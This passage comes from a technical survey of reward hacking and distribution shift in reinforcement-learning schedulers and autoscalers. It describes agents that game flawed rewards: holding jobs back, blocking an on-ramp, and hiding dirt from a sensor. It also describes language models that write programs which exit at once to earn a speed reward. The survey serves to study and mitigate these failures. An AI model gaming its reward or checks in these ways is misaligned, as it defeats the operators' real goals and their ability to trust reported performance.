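| 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 100 |
| 6 | 4 | 0 | 7.6 | 76 |
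| 5 | 4 | 1 | 7.33 | 86 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 7 | 96 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 6.57 | 106 |
| 0 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 136 |
| 0 | 1 | 9 | 1 | 181 |

The first four agents move to B, which lowers both the mean and the operator's cost. A fifth move would cut the mean from 7.6 to 7.5, but holding back a job from A cuts it to 7.33. After that, every improvement in the reward raises the cost. The agents end up with a nearly perfect reward and a cost of 181 units, up from 100 before learning.

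### A bad reward or bad training

Poor service alone is not evidence of proxy failure, because the agents may have learned badly, in which case they also earn little of their own reward. On OpenWhisk, for example, the problem was the training, since the agent for the prime-number function earned far less reward when other agents trained alongside it.

To tell whether the problem is the learning or the reward, a designer needs separate records of the reward and of how well the system meets its goal. If both are low, more training or a better algorithm may help. If the reward is high or rising while performance on the goal falls, more training will probably lower that performance further.

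Poor training can also hide a bad reward. Agents that never try holding a job back will look well behaved in the two-server case, and the flaw in the reward will appear only when someone trains them for longer or lets them explore more.

### Hackable pairs of rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Let $J_P(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ under the proxy and $J_G(\pi)$ its expected return under the true goal. The proxy and the goal form a hackable pair if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

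$$J_P(\pi') > J_P(\pi) \quad \text{and} \quad J_G(\pi') < J_G(\pi).$$

A proxy reward and a goal are a hackable pair if some change of policy raises the proxy and harms the goal. The pair in the two-server case is hackable because switching from the best split to serving a single job does this.

A proxy can sometimes leave things out safely. In one of their examples, a robot can clean any of three equally valuable rooms. If the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom, no change in which rooms get cleaned can raise the proxy while lowering the true value. If it counts only the attic, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms.

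This safety disappears once the robot can choose at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic half the time and never cleans anything else. Another cleans the kitchen every time and the attic 40% of the time. The proxy that counts two rooms leaves out the kitchen, so it gives the first policy 0.5 and the second 0.4, even though the second is better.

Skalse and colleagues prove that when an agent can choose freely among random policies, the proxy and the goal are hackable, meaning that some change of policy raises the proxy and lowers the goal, unless the proxy is constant or ranks all policies exactly as the goal does. The proof is short for policies that can remember a coin toss. Suppose the proxy and the goal agree on the best and worst policies, and scale both so that the worst scores 0 and the best scores 1. An agent that tosses a fair coin at the start, then follows either the best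 or the worst policy throughout, averages 0.5 on both. If another policy scores 0.6 on the proxy and 0.4 on the goal, switching to it from the coin toss raises the proxy and lowers the goal. Some switch of this kind exists unless every policy's proxy score equals its goal score.

The result also holds when only policies that are close to optimal on the proxy, or only nearly deterministic policies, are considered. It does not hold for a finite list of policies, where Skalse and colleagues show that useful unhackable proxies exist. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a detail of that theorem by requiring that the policies' visit counts do not all lie on one line. The original statement fails for two policies, whose visit counts always lie on one line. If the goal ranks one policy above the other, a proxy that isn't constant must rank them either the same way, which makes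 it equivalent to the goal, or the opposite way, which makes it hackable.

An allocator trained in a simulator can exploit errors in the simulator as well as errors in the reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves a similar impossibility result for simulator errors, but has no matching exception for finite lists of policies.

Nearly every practical reward is hackable by this standard, so an operator can't use the label to identify the dangerous ones. Skalse and colleagues admit that their definition may be too strict, because it counts policies that no training run would reach, and a hackable reward may never lead to hacking.

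### Why improvement turns into harm

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a different account, which describes the path that training takes. It represents each policy by its occupancy measure, a list of how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The expected return is the sum of these frequencies, weighted by the rewards. The possible lists form a solid shape with flat sides, because no frequency can be negative and taking one action more often means taking others less often.

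Suppose an agent chooses the share $x$ of jobs to send to a faster server and, separately, the share $y$ of jobs for which to skip a backup. Both shares lie between 0 and 1, so the possible choices form a square. Skipping backups saves time but puts data at risk. The proxy measures speed as $x + 0.5y$, while the operator's goal is $x - 0.5y$.

| Stage of training | $x$ | $y$ | Proxy | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
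| Start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Reaches the edge of the square | 1 | 0.75 | 1.375 | 0.625 |
| End | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

From the middle of the square, training moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. This is within 90 degrees of the direction that raises the goal fastest, so the goal improves too. At the edge, the agent already sends every job to the faster server, so it can raise the proxy further only by skipping more backups, which lowers the goal. In larger problems, training may reach many such edges, and the goal could start falling each time training changes direction.

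The same picture gives a rule for when to stop. Suppose the designer knows that the angle between the proxy and the goal is at most $\theta$. Training should stop before the first step for which

$$\frac{\text{gain in the proxy}}{\text{distance moved}} < \sin(\theta)\,\lVert R_P \rVert,$$

where $\lVert R_P \rVert$ is the length of the proxy's reward vector, leaving out any part that no policy can affect. In the example the angle is about 53 degrees, so the threshold is about 0.89. The gain per unit of distance is 1.12 on the way to the edge and 0.5 along it, so the rule stops training at the edge, where the goal is highest.

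However, the rule is pessimistic. A goal of $0.2x + 1.1y$ lies at the same angle from the proxy, on the other side. An operator with that goal loses about a fifth of the achievable value by stopping at the edge.

Karwowski and colleagues tested these ideas on small grids, trees and random decision problems. They blended pairs of random rewards to make proxies at various distances from the true reward. In 19.3% of 30,400 cases, the true reward rose and then fell as they optimised the proxy harder. Early stopping prevented every fall, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The 19.3% comes from random rewards in artificial problems, so it doesn't estimate how often an engineer's reward fails. The losses from early stopping are more worrying because they tended to grow with the angle between the proxy and the true reward, and a designer who doesn't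 know that angle has to assume a large one.

### Proxies that work until someone optimises them

Designers usually choose a proxy because it tracks the goal under ordinary behaviour. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use this observation to define reward hacking relative to a base policy, such as the rule an operator already uses. A reward counts as a proxy if its correlation $r$ with the true reward is positive across the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

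In the two-server case, suppose the base policy sends each job to B with probability 0.1 and otherwise to A. It never holds a job back, so the mean delay is always a tenth of the total and the correlation is perfect. The reward still fails as soon as agents start holding jobs back, because the correlation was measured when no jobs were held.

The three accounts place the start of the problem at different points in that example. The pair of rewards is hackable before any training starts. In the pattern Karwowski and colleagues describe, harm begins with the first job held back, when the cost rises from 76 to 86. The base policy's average cost is 91.9, so Laidlaw and colleagues would call it hacking only at the second job held back, when the cost reaches 96. Their threshold is probably the most useful for an operator deciding whether to replace a working system, but it can miss a decline from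 the new policy's own earlier, better performance.

### The cars that never merge

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, measured a failure much like that of the held-back jobs. They simulated a highway with an on-ramp. Most cars followed a standard model of human driving, and a policy trained with PPO set the acceleration of the others. The policy observed the position and speed of each car it controlled and of the cars directly ahead of and behind it.

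The true goal was a short average commute with little acceleration. The proxy replaced commute time with average velocity. Keeping a car from merging can raise the average velocity, because a merging car slows the cars on the highway. Suppose 20 highway cars travel at 25 metres a second when nobody merges, and at 22 when one car merges at 15. The average over all 21 cars is 21.7 with the merge, but 23.8 if the merging car stands still on the ramp and its passengers never arrive.

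Pan and colleagues varied the width and depth of the neural networks. Smaller networks learned to merge and slowed the other cars slightly. Larger ones stopped the cars they controlled on the ramp, which raised the average velocity but sharply increased the average commute time. Beyond a certain size, the proxy reward suddenly rose and the true reward fell, so a designer who tested only small networks would have had little warning.

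The researchers tried nine flawed proxies in four environments, including a simulated epidemic and a video game. Five led to a lower true reward, four of them abruptly. Others were harmless, such as a traffic reward that gave too little weight to acceleration. Other kinds of capability mattered besides network size. In a traffic test with a fixed network size, finer control over acceleration left the proxy reward about the same but lowered the true reward.

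Laidlaw and colleagues later trained on the same kind of proxy and found the same blocked ramp. The resulting true reward was about 25 times as bad as that of the human driving model. They also found that velocity correlated positively with the true reward under human-like driving, whereas Pan and colleagues had found a negative correlation for policies taken from training. The two teams calculated the correlation differently, one over individual moments and the other over whole runs, but the contrast still fits the idea that a proxy's reliability depends on the driving policy.

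In computing, as with the on-ramp, an allocator rewarded for the speed of running jobs can raise that speed by keeping new jobs in the queue.

### Cases in computing systems

Several allocation studies contain measured examples, though they don't always use the term. Golla and colleagues trained agents with the same penalty for every late task, and the agents had fewer late tasks overall but more late critical ones. In Mao, Gong and Xiao's routing experiments, a router could relieve its own links by sending traffic towards congestion further away. Both studies used simulations.

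It is harder to tell how often live schedulers, autoscalers or congestion controllers fail in this way. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour from across machine learning, 16 of them previously undocumented, and reports that such stories mostly circulate informally among researchers. The collection covers far more than resource allocation and mixes failures with successes, but it suggests that published cases are a poor guide to how common the problem is.

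The record for computing systems probably also has gaps. A team that notices a bad reward during development will usually fix it and publish only the final version. A company that notices one in production would have to admit to poor service to report it. An operator who tracks only the quantity in the reward won't notice the problem. These explanations are plausible, but they don't come from a survey.

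### What several agents add

Each agent can have an incentive to exploit a flawed score. At the best split in the two-server case, removing one job from A would cut the mean delay from 7.5 to 7.22 units. An agent on A with a difference reward receives −0.28 for running its job and would receive zero for holding it back. An agent on B would also gain by holding back. The clear signal from a difference reward only helps the agents find this flaw sooner. If each agent's reward were minus its own job's delay, with zero for a job held back, every agent would gain by holding its job back regardless of what the others did, and no job would run.

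A shared reward also makes failures coincide. Suppose ten clusters each have an allocator, and any reward design has a 10% chance of a serious flaw that makes the cluster fail. If ten teams write their rewards independently, the chance that five or more clusters fail is about 0.16%. If all ten use the same reward, the chance that all ten fail is 10%. The expected number of failures is one in both cases, but spare capacity elsewhere can cover for one failed cluster, not ten. Comparing the clusters wouldn't reveal a shared flaw either, because they would all behave alike. Real teams make similar mistakes, so ten separate rewards would be less independent than this example assumes.

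Agents can also increase the reward by shifting problems to parts of the system it doesn't measure. If the reward in the two-server case counted only delays on B, the agents could maximize it by sending every job to A. The measured delay would fall from 25 units to zero, but the total delay would rise from 75 to 100. Pan and colleagues describe a city that monitors traffic only on its highways and so pushes congestion onto local streets.

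They also measured a case of this type, in which one of their nine proxies counted velocity only near the merge, and larger policies again achieved a sharply lower true reward. A single policy drove all the learned cars, so this is evidence about narrow measures, not about several agents learning at once. The routing results are more relevant to that case because separate routers were learning at the same time, but they are preliminary. The claim that more agents make proxy failure worse still rests mostly on argument.

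### Staying close to a trusted policy

If a proxy is reliable only under the base policy's behaviour, one remedy is to penalise the learner for straying from it. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on the true improvement over the base policy $\pi_0$:

$$\frac{J_G(\pi) - J_G(\pi_0)}{\sigma_G} \ \ge\ \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{J_P(\pi) - J_P(\pi_0)}{\sigma_P} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\,\right).$$

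Here $\sigma_G$ and $\sigma_P$ are the standard deviations of the true reward and the proxy under the base policy. The quantity $\chi^2$ measures how far the new policy's occupancy measure is from the base policy's. Suppose the proxy improves by 1.5 standard deviations and $\chi^2$ is 4. With a correlation of 0.9, the true reward must improve by at least 0.7 standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.5, the bound is negative, so the true reward could fall.

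The bound covers only policies whose actions the base policy also sometimes takes. In the two-server case, if the base policy never holds jobs back, any policy that does is infinitely far from it. Agents under this penalty would therefore choose only among ways of splitting the ten jobs, and the mean delay and the total delay rank those the same way.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared two kinds of penalty with no penalty. One kept the policy's choice of action in each situation close to the base policy's, while the other kept the whole occupancy measure close, including which situations arise. The table shows the true reward, where higher is better.

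| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Epidemic | Blood glucose (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy with no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Proxy, with actions kept close | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 |
| Proxy, with occupancy kept close | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

Keeping occupancy close to the base policy's achieved about 85% of the possible improvement over that policy in the traffic and glucose tests, but only 11% in the epidemic test. Keeping actions close worked for traffic but failed in the other two. In the glucose simulation, slightly smaller insulin doses barely changed any single action but eventually pushed the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. An allocator that defers slightly more work each hour could build up a backlog in the same way.

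These figures use the penalty strength that gave each method the best true reward. An operator who can't measure the true reward would have to choose the strength some other way, though the occupancy penalty worked over a fairly wide range. The remedy also needs a decent base policy, and it discourages good new strategies along with bad ones.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) develops a robust version of the same framework. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses feedback to correct a flawed proxy and proves, under its own assumptions, that the repaired reward is unhackable relative to just two policies, the reference policy and the best policy for the repaired reward. This guarantee is modest, but it is enough to settle the practical question of whether the new policy is worse than the old one, and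 it avoids the impossibility result for larger sets of policies.

### Blocking known exploits

A designer who knows how agents might cheat can limit or penalise that behaviour. Osei (2026) tested this in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, using a robot on a 5-by-5 grid with four patches of dirt. The robot could carry dirt to a bin or cover it with a rug, and its reward came from a sensor that couldn't detect covered dirt. Trained on the sensor alone, the robot covered two patches and delivered none. With a penalty for covering dirt and for ending an episode with undelivered dirt, it covered none and delivered two. The sensor score was 23 in both cases.

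The result is weaker than it looks because the second robot also learned from 20 demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, newer experience overwrote these demonstrations and the robot's performance fell back towards the baseline, so the penalty alone may not have been enough. Osei also reports that the second robot ended its run with a piece of undelivered dirt, one of the two exploits that the penalty targeted. The test used only one layout and one final run for each robot.

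The larger difficulty is that the penalty covered only exploits Osei already knew about. Laidlaw and colleagues object that constraints merely replace the problem of writing a good reward with that of writing good constraints. In the two-server case, a rule against holding jobs back would stop the original failure, but the agents might instead answer jobs immediately with an error message, if they were able to.

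### Rewards that count only after the main task succeeds

A weighted sum of rewards can fail even if each reward is a sound measure. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, studied this in language model training, where a reward for correct answers is often combined with a reward for brevity or speed, which is usually easier to earn. Some models learned to write programs that exited immediately, earning the speed reward without solving the problem.

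An allocator might earn 1 point for finishing a job on time and 1 point for using little hardware. A policy that always saves hardware but finishes only 10% of jobs on time averages 1.1 points per job. A policy that finishes 91% of jobs on time but saves hardware on only 10% averages 1.01, so training favours the first policy.

Li and colleagues propose giving credit for the easier goal only when the agent achieves the main one. The frugal policy then averages 0.2, while the other still averages 1.01. With a four-billion-parameter language model, the method solved 58.1% of problems within four attempts, compared with 22.0% for simple addition, and its answers were 44% shorter than those of a model trained only for correctness. Lowering the weight on brevity delayed the collapse but did not prevent it, and a weight that was safe for one model size failed for another.

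Li and colleagues did not test allocators, but the idea is easy to apply to SIMPPO's reward, which can rank a slow, fully used function above one that meets its target with some hardware idle. If utilisation counted only when the function met its target, a fully used function at twice its target latency would score 0.15 instead of 0.85. But an overloaded function that can't meet its target would then earn no reward for using its hardware well.

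Another proposal, *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026), gives less weight to rewards that seem unreliable. The method trains several estimators, collects several ratings of each action, and discounts the reward where they disagree. The paper reports up to 93.6% less reward hacking in grid worlds and simulated control tasks with artificial raters. The method assumes that disagreement is greatest where the reward is most wrong. That could be true of rewards learned from human ratings, but the mean delay of served jobs is an exact number that every estimator can learn, so the estimators could all agree even when that reward is wrong.

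### Measures kept out of the reward

The simplest check is to track something the agents aren't rewarded for. In the two-server case, a count of finished jobs would reveal the failure as soon as a job was held back. The right measure is easy to pick there because the exploit is already known, but in a real service an operator would do better to track several measures, such as completed requests, the longest wait and the load on neighbouring systems.

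If nobody can measure the goal directly, another option is to compare a new policy's actions with those of a trusted one. Pan and colleagues tried this on 23 policies for the highway merge, 7 of which they had labelled as problematic. Their detectors gave a problematic policy a higher score than an acceptable one between 53% and 71% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Some reached up to 89% on other tasks, but each detector fell below 60% on at least one task. The detectors compared only actions, which may partly explain these weak results, since penalties on actions also worked poorly in the epidemic and glucose simulations.

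A held-out measure also loses its value if training starts to target it. An operator who retrains an allocator until the count of finished jobs looks right has made that count part of the reward, even if it never appears in the formula. Laidlaw and colleagues ran into a version of this problem with language models. They used a large, fairly robust reward model as the true goal and a smaller one as the proxy. They didn't train a policy on the large model for comparison because they found that, with enough optimisation, a policy could exploit it too.

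## What happens when conditions differ from training

An allocator with a sound reward can still perform badly after deployment, because training only corrects mistakes in the conditions it covers. Traffic may grow, operators may replace machines, customers may submit new kinds of jobs, and other agents may arrive or change their policies. On OpenWhisk, for example, agents that had trained alone made one another's functions run several times slower once they shared a cluster.

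### Four changes to the two servers

Suppose the ten agents have learned the best split in training, with five jobs on each server and a total delay of 75 units. The table shows what happens after each of four changes if the agents keep to what they learned.

| What changes | Example | Total delay with the old policy | Total delay with a better one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload | Twenty jobs arrive, and half still go to each server | 200 | 175 |
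| Hardware | B takes twice as long over every job | 100 | 88 |
| Job structure | The jobs form five pairs, and the second job of a pair must wait for the first | 75 | 50 |
| Other agents | Three agents on A switch to B for good | 84 | 75 |

If B's delays double, the old split gives a total delay of 100 units, which is no better than leaving B unused. Sending two or three jobs to B would reduce the total to 88. In the row on job structure, the total is the sum of the pairs' start-to-finish times. If the first job of every pair runs on B and the second on A, each pair takes 15 units, but running both on B would take only 10.

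Agents can respond to a change only if their observations reveal it. An agent that observes only the number of waiting jobs can't detect that B has slowed down. Adding recent delays to its observations gives it the information it needs, but if delays never rose this far in training, its network wasn't trained on delays that long.

### Lost competence and the wrong goal

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) distinguishes two ways a policy can fail in unfamiliar conditions. It may lose its competence and act more or less erratically. Or it may stay competent but work towards a goal its designer did not intend, which is called goal misgeneralisation.

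Suppose an allocator is rewarded for jobs that finish on time. In training, servers with short queues always finish jobs on time, so a policy that picks servers with short queues earns as much as one that picks servers that do the work. Then a faulty server starts to crash every job on arrival. Its queue is always empty, and the allocator is still good at finding short queues, so it sends that server more and more jobs. Unlike in proxy failure, the reward was correct throughout, but nothing in training favored one aim over the other.

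The distinction affects the choice of remedy. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a policy that plans with a learned model of its environment. Improving the model should reduce incompetence, but a policy with the wrong goal will also pursue that goal more effectively. In the example, a policy with more accurate queue forecasts would send jobs to the broken server sooner.

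The clearest evidence of goal misgeneralisation, in which a policy competently pursues the wrong goal, comes from agents trained on Procgen, a set of video games with randomly generated levels. These agents failed in slightly modified versions of the games. Tests of allocators usually record only how far performance drops, so they can't distinguish goal misgeneralisation from incompetence.

### Six algorithms against a simple rule

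*When Does Deep RL Beat Calibrated Baselines?* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests changes in workload with the benchmark RLScale-Bench, which simulates one service on Kubernetes. An agent decides how many identical copies (replicas) of the service to run, from one to ten. Every 15 seconds, it observes processor and memory use, the request rate, latency, errors and the current number of replicas. It can then add or remove up to two replicas or do nothing. The reward subtracts 0.01 for each replica at each step, and 1 for each step in which the service misses its target for latency or errors (a violation).

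The researchers trained six common algorithms for 50,000 steps each, with five random seeds per algorithm. All the training used "variable" traffic, which wandered at random between 30 and 250 requests a minute. They then tested the policies on that traffic and on five other patterns, without retraining. For comparison, they used the rule built into Kubernetes, which sets the number of replicas to

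$$\left\lceil \text{current replicas} \times \frac{\text{processor use}}{70\%} \right\rceil .$$

The table shows the average number of violations in each test.

| Method | Constant | Periodic | Ramp | Variable (training) | Bursty | Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10.8 | 30.0 | 15.0 |
| PPO | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12.6 | 13.7 | 19.1 |
| A2C | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 12.9 | 12.4 | 23.3 |
| DQN | 0.1 | 5.3 | 6.1 | 31.2 | 17.4 | 32.5 |
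| SAC | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.9 | 8.1 | 18.9 |
| TD3 | 0.5 | 452.1 | 593.2 | 475.2 | 75.0 | 180.0 |
| DDPG | 0.9 | 753.5 | 988.6 | 791.9 | 125.0 | 300.0 |

PPO had no violations on constant, periodic or steadily rising traffic. Those patterns stayed within the range of request rates used in training and mostly changed slowly. PPO did worse on bursty traffic, with random spikes of up to 300 requests a minute, and on flash traffic, which jumped from 80 to 240 and then fell back.

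Zhang and colleagues present these two results as a failure to adapt to unfamiliar traffic. But PPO's violations rose only slightly, from 12.6 on its training traffic to 13.7 on bursty traffic. SAC is better evidence that the shift did harm, since its violations rose from 1.9 in training to 8.1 and 18.9.

### Checking the benchmark's conclusions

The paper's table shows the rule trailing the best learners on bursty traffic but not on flash traffic, although the summary says it trails on both. On flash traffic, the rule averaged fewer violations than every learner, and PPO cost about 43% more than the rule. However, violations varied so much between seeds that PPO and SAC may be as good as the rule there.

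On bursty traffic, PPO had 54% fewer violations than the rule and cost 24% more. This is a good trade under the reward function. PPO averaged about half a replica more than the rule, which subtracted roughly 1.3 points over 240 steps, but it avoided about 16 violations that would have subtracted a point each.

The rule might have made the same trade with a lower target. The paper calls the rule calibrated but tests only the standard 70% target. By the paper's formula for processor use, a target of around 57% would have made the rule cost about as much as PPO on bursty traffic and left more spare capacity for a spike. A fair test would therefore compare the two at equal cost.

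The paper also concludes that algorithms built for discrete choices, such as PPO and DQN, suit this task far better than those built for continuous ones. The continuous algorithms output a number between −1 and 1, which the benchmark converts into one of the five actions. But SAC, which is also continuous, had the fewest violations of all the learners on variable, bursty and flash traffic, so the conversion can't be the whole reason that TD3 and DDPG failed.

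DDPG settled on a single replica in all five runs. TD3's averages and spreads almost exactly match what would result if three of its runs had also stuck at one replica and the other two at ten. Short training may therefore be a better explanation, as the researchers acknowledge.

The rule has the lowest cost on every workload only if DDPG is excluded. On constant traffic, DDPG's single replica cost half as much as the rule and caused only 0.9 violations. Zhang and colleagues leave DDPG out of the ranking because it fails so badly elsewhere, which is reasonable for an operator who expects traffic to change.

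Some of the absolute numbers cannot be right as described. A test lasts 240 steps and each bad step counts as one violation, so a test can have at most 240 violations, yet DDPG averages 988.6 on rising traffic. At $0.01 per replica per step, even one replica would cost $2.40 per test, but the reported costs are all below one cent. The relative costs match the reported numbers of replicas, so comparisons between methods are more reliable than the absolute numbers.

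### New arrival rates and bigger clusters

Decima, the scheduler that learns from a count of unfinished jobs, had a harder task in an earlier test. It schedules jobs on Spark, a system for processing large datasets. Each job consists of stages that depend on one another, and Decima chooses which stage runs next and how many executors, or worker processes, each job gets.

In 2019, Mao and colleagues trained versions of Decima on different job arrival rates and tested them in a simulation where jobs arrived every 45 seconds on average. The best fixed method was a carefully tuned form of fair sharing.

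| Method | Average completion time (seconds) |
|---|---|
| Tuned fair sharing | 91.2 |
| Decima, trained at 45 seconds | 65.4 |
| Decima, trained at 75 seconds | 104.8 |
| Decima, trained on a mix from 42 to 75 seconds | 82.3 |
| Decima, trained on the mix and given the arrival rate | 76.6 |

The policy was trained with one job arriving every 75 seconds, which used about half the cluster's capacity. When jobs arrived every 45 seconds, the load rose to about 85% and the policy did 15% worse than fair sharing. A policy trained on a mix of arrival rates beat fair sharing but was still 26% slower than one trained only at the test rate. Giving it the arrival rate as an input reduced that gap to 17%. The mix included rates close to the test rate, so this result shows the value of broad training more than an ability to handle new conditions.

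A different version of Decima starved large jobs. It was trained only on fixed batches, where no new jobs arrive to push a large job back further. When jobs arrived continuously at loads above 65%, its average completion time was worse than under fair sharing, so the reward suffered too. This looks a little like goal misgeneralisation, because the policy kept clearing small jobs in an orderly way when that no longer served its purpose. Mao and colleagues did not test that interpretation.

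Changes in scale hurt performance much less. On a workload of 150 jobs and 10,000 executors taken from an industrial record, a policy trained with a fifteenth of the jobs was about 8% slower than one trained at full scale, and one trained with a tenth of the executors was 3% slower. The paper's text describes these differences as reductions in completion time, but its table shows increases. Both increases are small compared with the variation between runs.

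Decima's design helps explain this. Its network applies the same small calculations to every job and stage, so the number of inputs can vary. It also learns how many executors each kind of job can use efficiently, and that number stays the same on a bigger cluster.

A policy trained in a simulator faces different conditions when it runs on real machines. Mao and colleagues compared their simulator with a real Spark cluster and found average errors of up to 5% for jobs running alone and up to 9% for jobs sharing the cluster. When the simulator left out the time it takes to move an executor between jobs, it consistently underestimated running times, and a policy trained in it would move executors too readily.

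### Moving a policy between job records

RLScheduler, a learned scheduler for supercomputers, was tested more broadly. Its developers trained a separate policy on each of four records of submitted jobs, then ran every policy on the other records and on a fifth from a far larger machine. They measured slowdown, which is roughly a job's combined waiting and running time divided by its running time.

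| Job record | Policy trained on it | Policies trained on other records | Best fixed rule | Worst fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDSC-SP2 (real) | 466 | 1,017 to 1,543 | 1,232 | 3,001 |
| HPC2N (real) | 186 | 170 to 300 | 118 | 661 |
| Lublin-1 (synthetic) | 255 | 283 to 483 | 258 | 22,275 |
| Lublin-2 (synthetic) | 725 | 649 to 805 | 698 | 11,265 |
| ANL Intrepid (real) | – | 8.9 to 9.9 | 8.4 | 35.1 |

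On SDSC-SP2, policies trained on other records more than doubled the slowdown, but on HPC2N and Lublin-2, some of them beat the policy trained on the record itself. The developers concluded that a transferred policy is never worse than an unsuitable fixed rule. That is a weak claim when the worst rule has a slowdown of 22,275, and one result contradicts it. When the scheduler could also fit small jobs into gaps, one transferred policy had a slowdown of 4.56 on ANL Intrepid, compared with 4.12 for the worst rule.

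### A router that held up

Jha, Hooper and colleagues (2024), in *Learned Best-Effort LLM Serving*, reported a more encouraging result. Their policy routes each request to one of three language models, which have 125 million, 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters and share four graphics processors. The largest model gives the best answers but can't keep up when many requests arrive. For each answer, the policy receives a reward based on the model's accuracy on that type of question, or no reward if the answer is late.

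The router observes the type of question, the number of requests each model is handling and an estimate of the current arrival rate. In training, the arrival rate jumped at random and four types of question were equally common. Jha and colleagues tested the router on two bursty patterns without retraining. In the first pattern, they checked every run of 20 consecutive requests. The router reached at least 96% of the best possible score in 1,264 of these runs, compared with 307 for the largest model alone. The largest model had more perfect runs, 307 against 142, because the router sometimes traded a little accuracy for being on time.

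The router also outperformed each single model when all the requests were of one type, though its choices still reflected its training. Using a small model hurts results most on HellaSwag questions, so the router had learned to reserve the largest model for them. When every request was a HellaSwag question, there were no other types of request to withhold that model from, and the router used it slightly too often.

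Jha and colleagues compared the router only with fixed choices of one model. A simple rule that switches to a smaller model when the queue gets long would also adapt to bursts, so it is unclear how much of the gain required learning.

### Wide and narrow job graphs

Job structure can change even if the number of jobs stays the same. In *On the Role of DAG topology in Energy-Aware Cloud Scheduling*, Hattay, Ngole Mboula and colleagues (2026) trained some schedulers on "wide" jobs, with many tasks that can run at once, and others on jobs with long chains of tasks that must run in order. They then tested each group on the other kind of job, using four sets of simulated machines that differed in how speed and power use were related. All the schedulers had the same reward, which gave equal weight to finishing early and saving energy.

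In every comparison of the two specialists on the same jobs and machines, completion times and energy use differed by only about 4% or less, although the abstract refers to conditions under which such schedulers fail. The scheduler trained on the kind of job being tested did not always do better. When the faster machines were also the more efficient ones, the wide-job specialist finished chains slightly sooner than the chain specialist and used less energy.

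The study does show that the jobs used in training can change a policy's priorities. When the fast machines used more energy, the chain specialist finished both kinds of job sooner, and the wide-job specialist used less energy on both. Hattay and colleagues explain that each kind of job leads the scheduler into different situations during training, so each policy is trained more on a different part of the task.

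The simulation ran one job at a time, and every task could start as soon as it was ready. A poor choice therefore never delayed other customers' jobs, which may be why the differences were so small.

### Why the results disagree

Queues are probably one of the main reasons. In the standard model of a single server with random arrivals and random job lengths, the average time a job spends in the system is

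$$W = \frac{1}{c - \ell},$$

where $\ell$ is the load, $c$ is the usable capacity (1 if nothing goes to waste), and the unit of time is the average length of a job. Suppose an unsuitable policy wastes 5% of the capacity. At a load of 51%, $W$ rises from 2.04 to 2.27, or by 11%. At a load of 85%, it rises from 6.7 to 10, or by 50%. The same mistakes can therefore look harmless in a study without queues and serious in a busy cluster such as the one in the Decima test.

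The range of conditions seen in training also matters. Jha and colleagues' router had seen sudden changes during training, whereas RLScale-Bench trained its agents on traffic that drifted. Decima performed better when it could observe the job arrival rate, which suggests that the policy's inputs matter as well.

The studies also used different baselines. They compared the router with a fixed model, the graph specialists only with each other, and Decima with a rule tuned by hand for the test workload. If they had compared the router with an adaptive rule, or Decima with an untuned one, the results for these two systems might have looked much more alike.

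### New services and new agents

Changes in the other agents have received less attention. RLScale-Bench, Decima, RLScheduler and the job-graph study each have a single decision-maker, so they can't show what happens when another learner changes its policy.

The abstract of *Reclaimer* (2023) describes an allocator for applications built from small programs called microservices. The allocator adapts when the number or behaviour of these programs changes. On two benchmark applications, it met its service targets with 38.4% to 74.4% fewer processor cores than the industry's standard scaling method. Zhang and colleagues' warning about poorly tuned rules applies to such comparisons, because a standard method can look wasteful when it is set cautiously.

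SIMPPO lets new functions join by summarising the other agents in a few averages, but its agents still needed some retraining. Qiu (2024) explains more generally, in *Cloud Systems Management with Efficient and Robust Online Learning*, that training specialises a policy to one application and environment, so moving it elsewhere reduces its performance by an amount that is hard to predict. The problem is worse when several agents learn at once, because each agent's environment changes as the others learn (non-stationarity).

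### Training on more varied conditions

The most direct remedy is to include more conditions in training. This helped Decima, and *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that more varied levels can also reduce goal misgeneralisation, because the agent then meets cases where pursuing the substitute goal doesn't achieve the intended one. In the example of the crashing server, training would have to include servers that empty their queues without doing the work.

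Random variation may not include such cases often enough. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) found that agents trained in randomly varied grid worlds still pursued the wrong goal. Ordinary training maximises the average return, so it can neglect rare conditions. The paper instead recommends minimising the largest expected regret across conditions. Regret is the gap between a policy's return and the best possible return in the same conditions.

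The two-server case shows the difference. Suppose B sometimes takes twice as long over every job, and the agents can't tell when.

| Jobs on B | Total delay when B is normal | Total delay when B is slow | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
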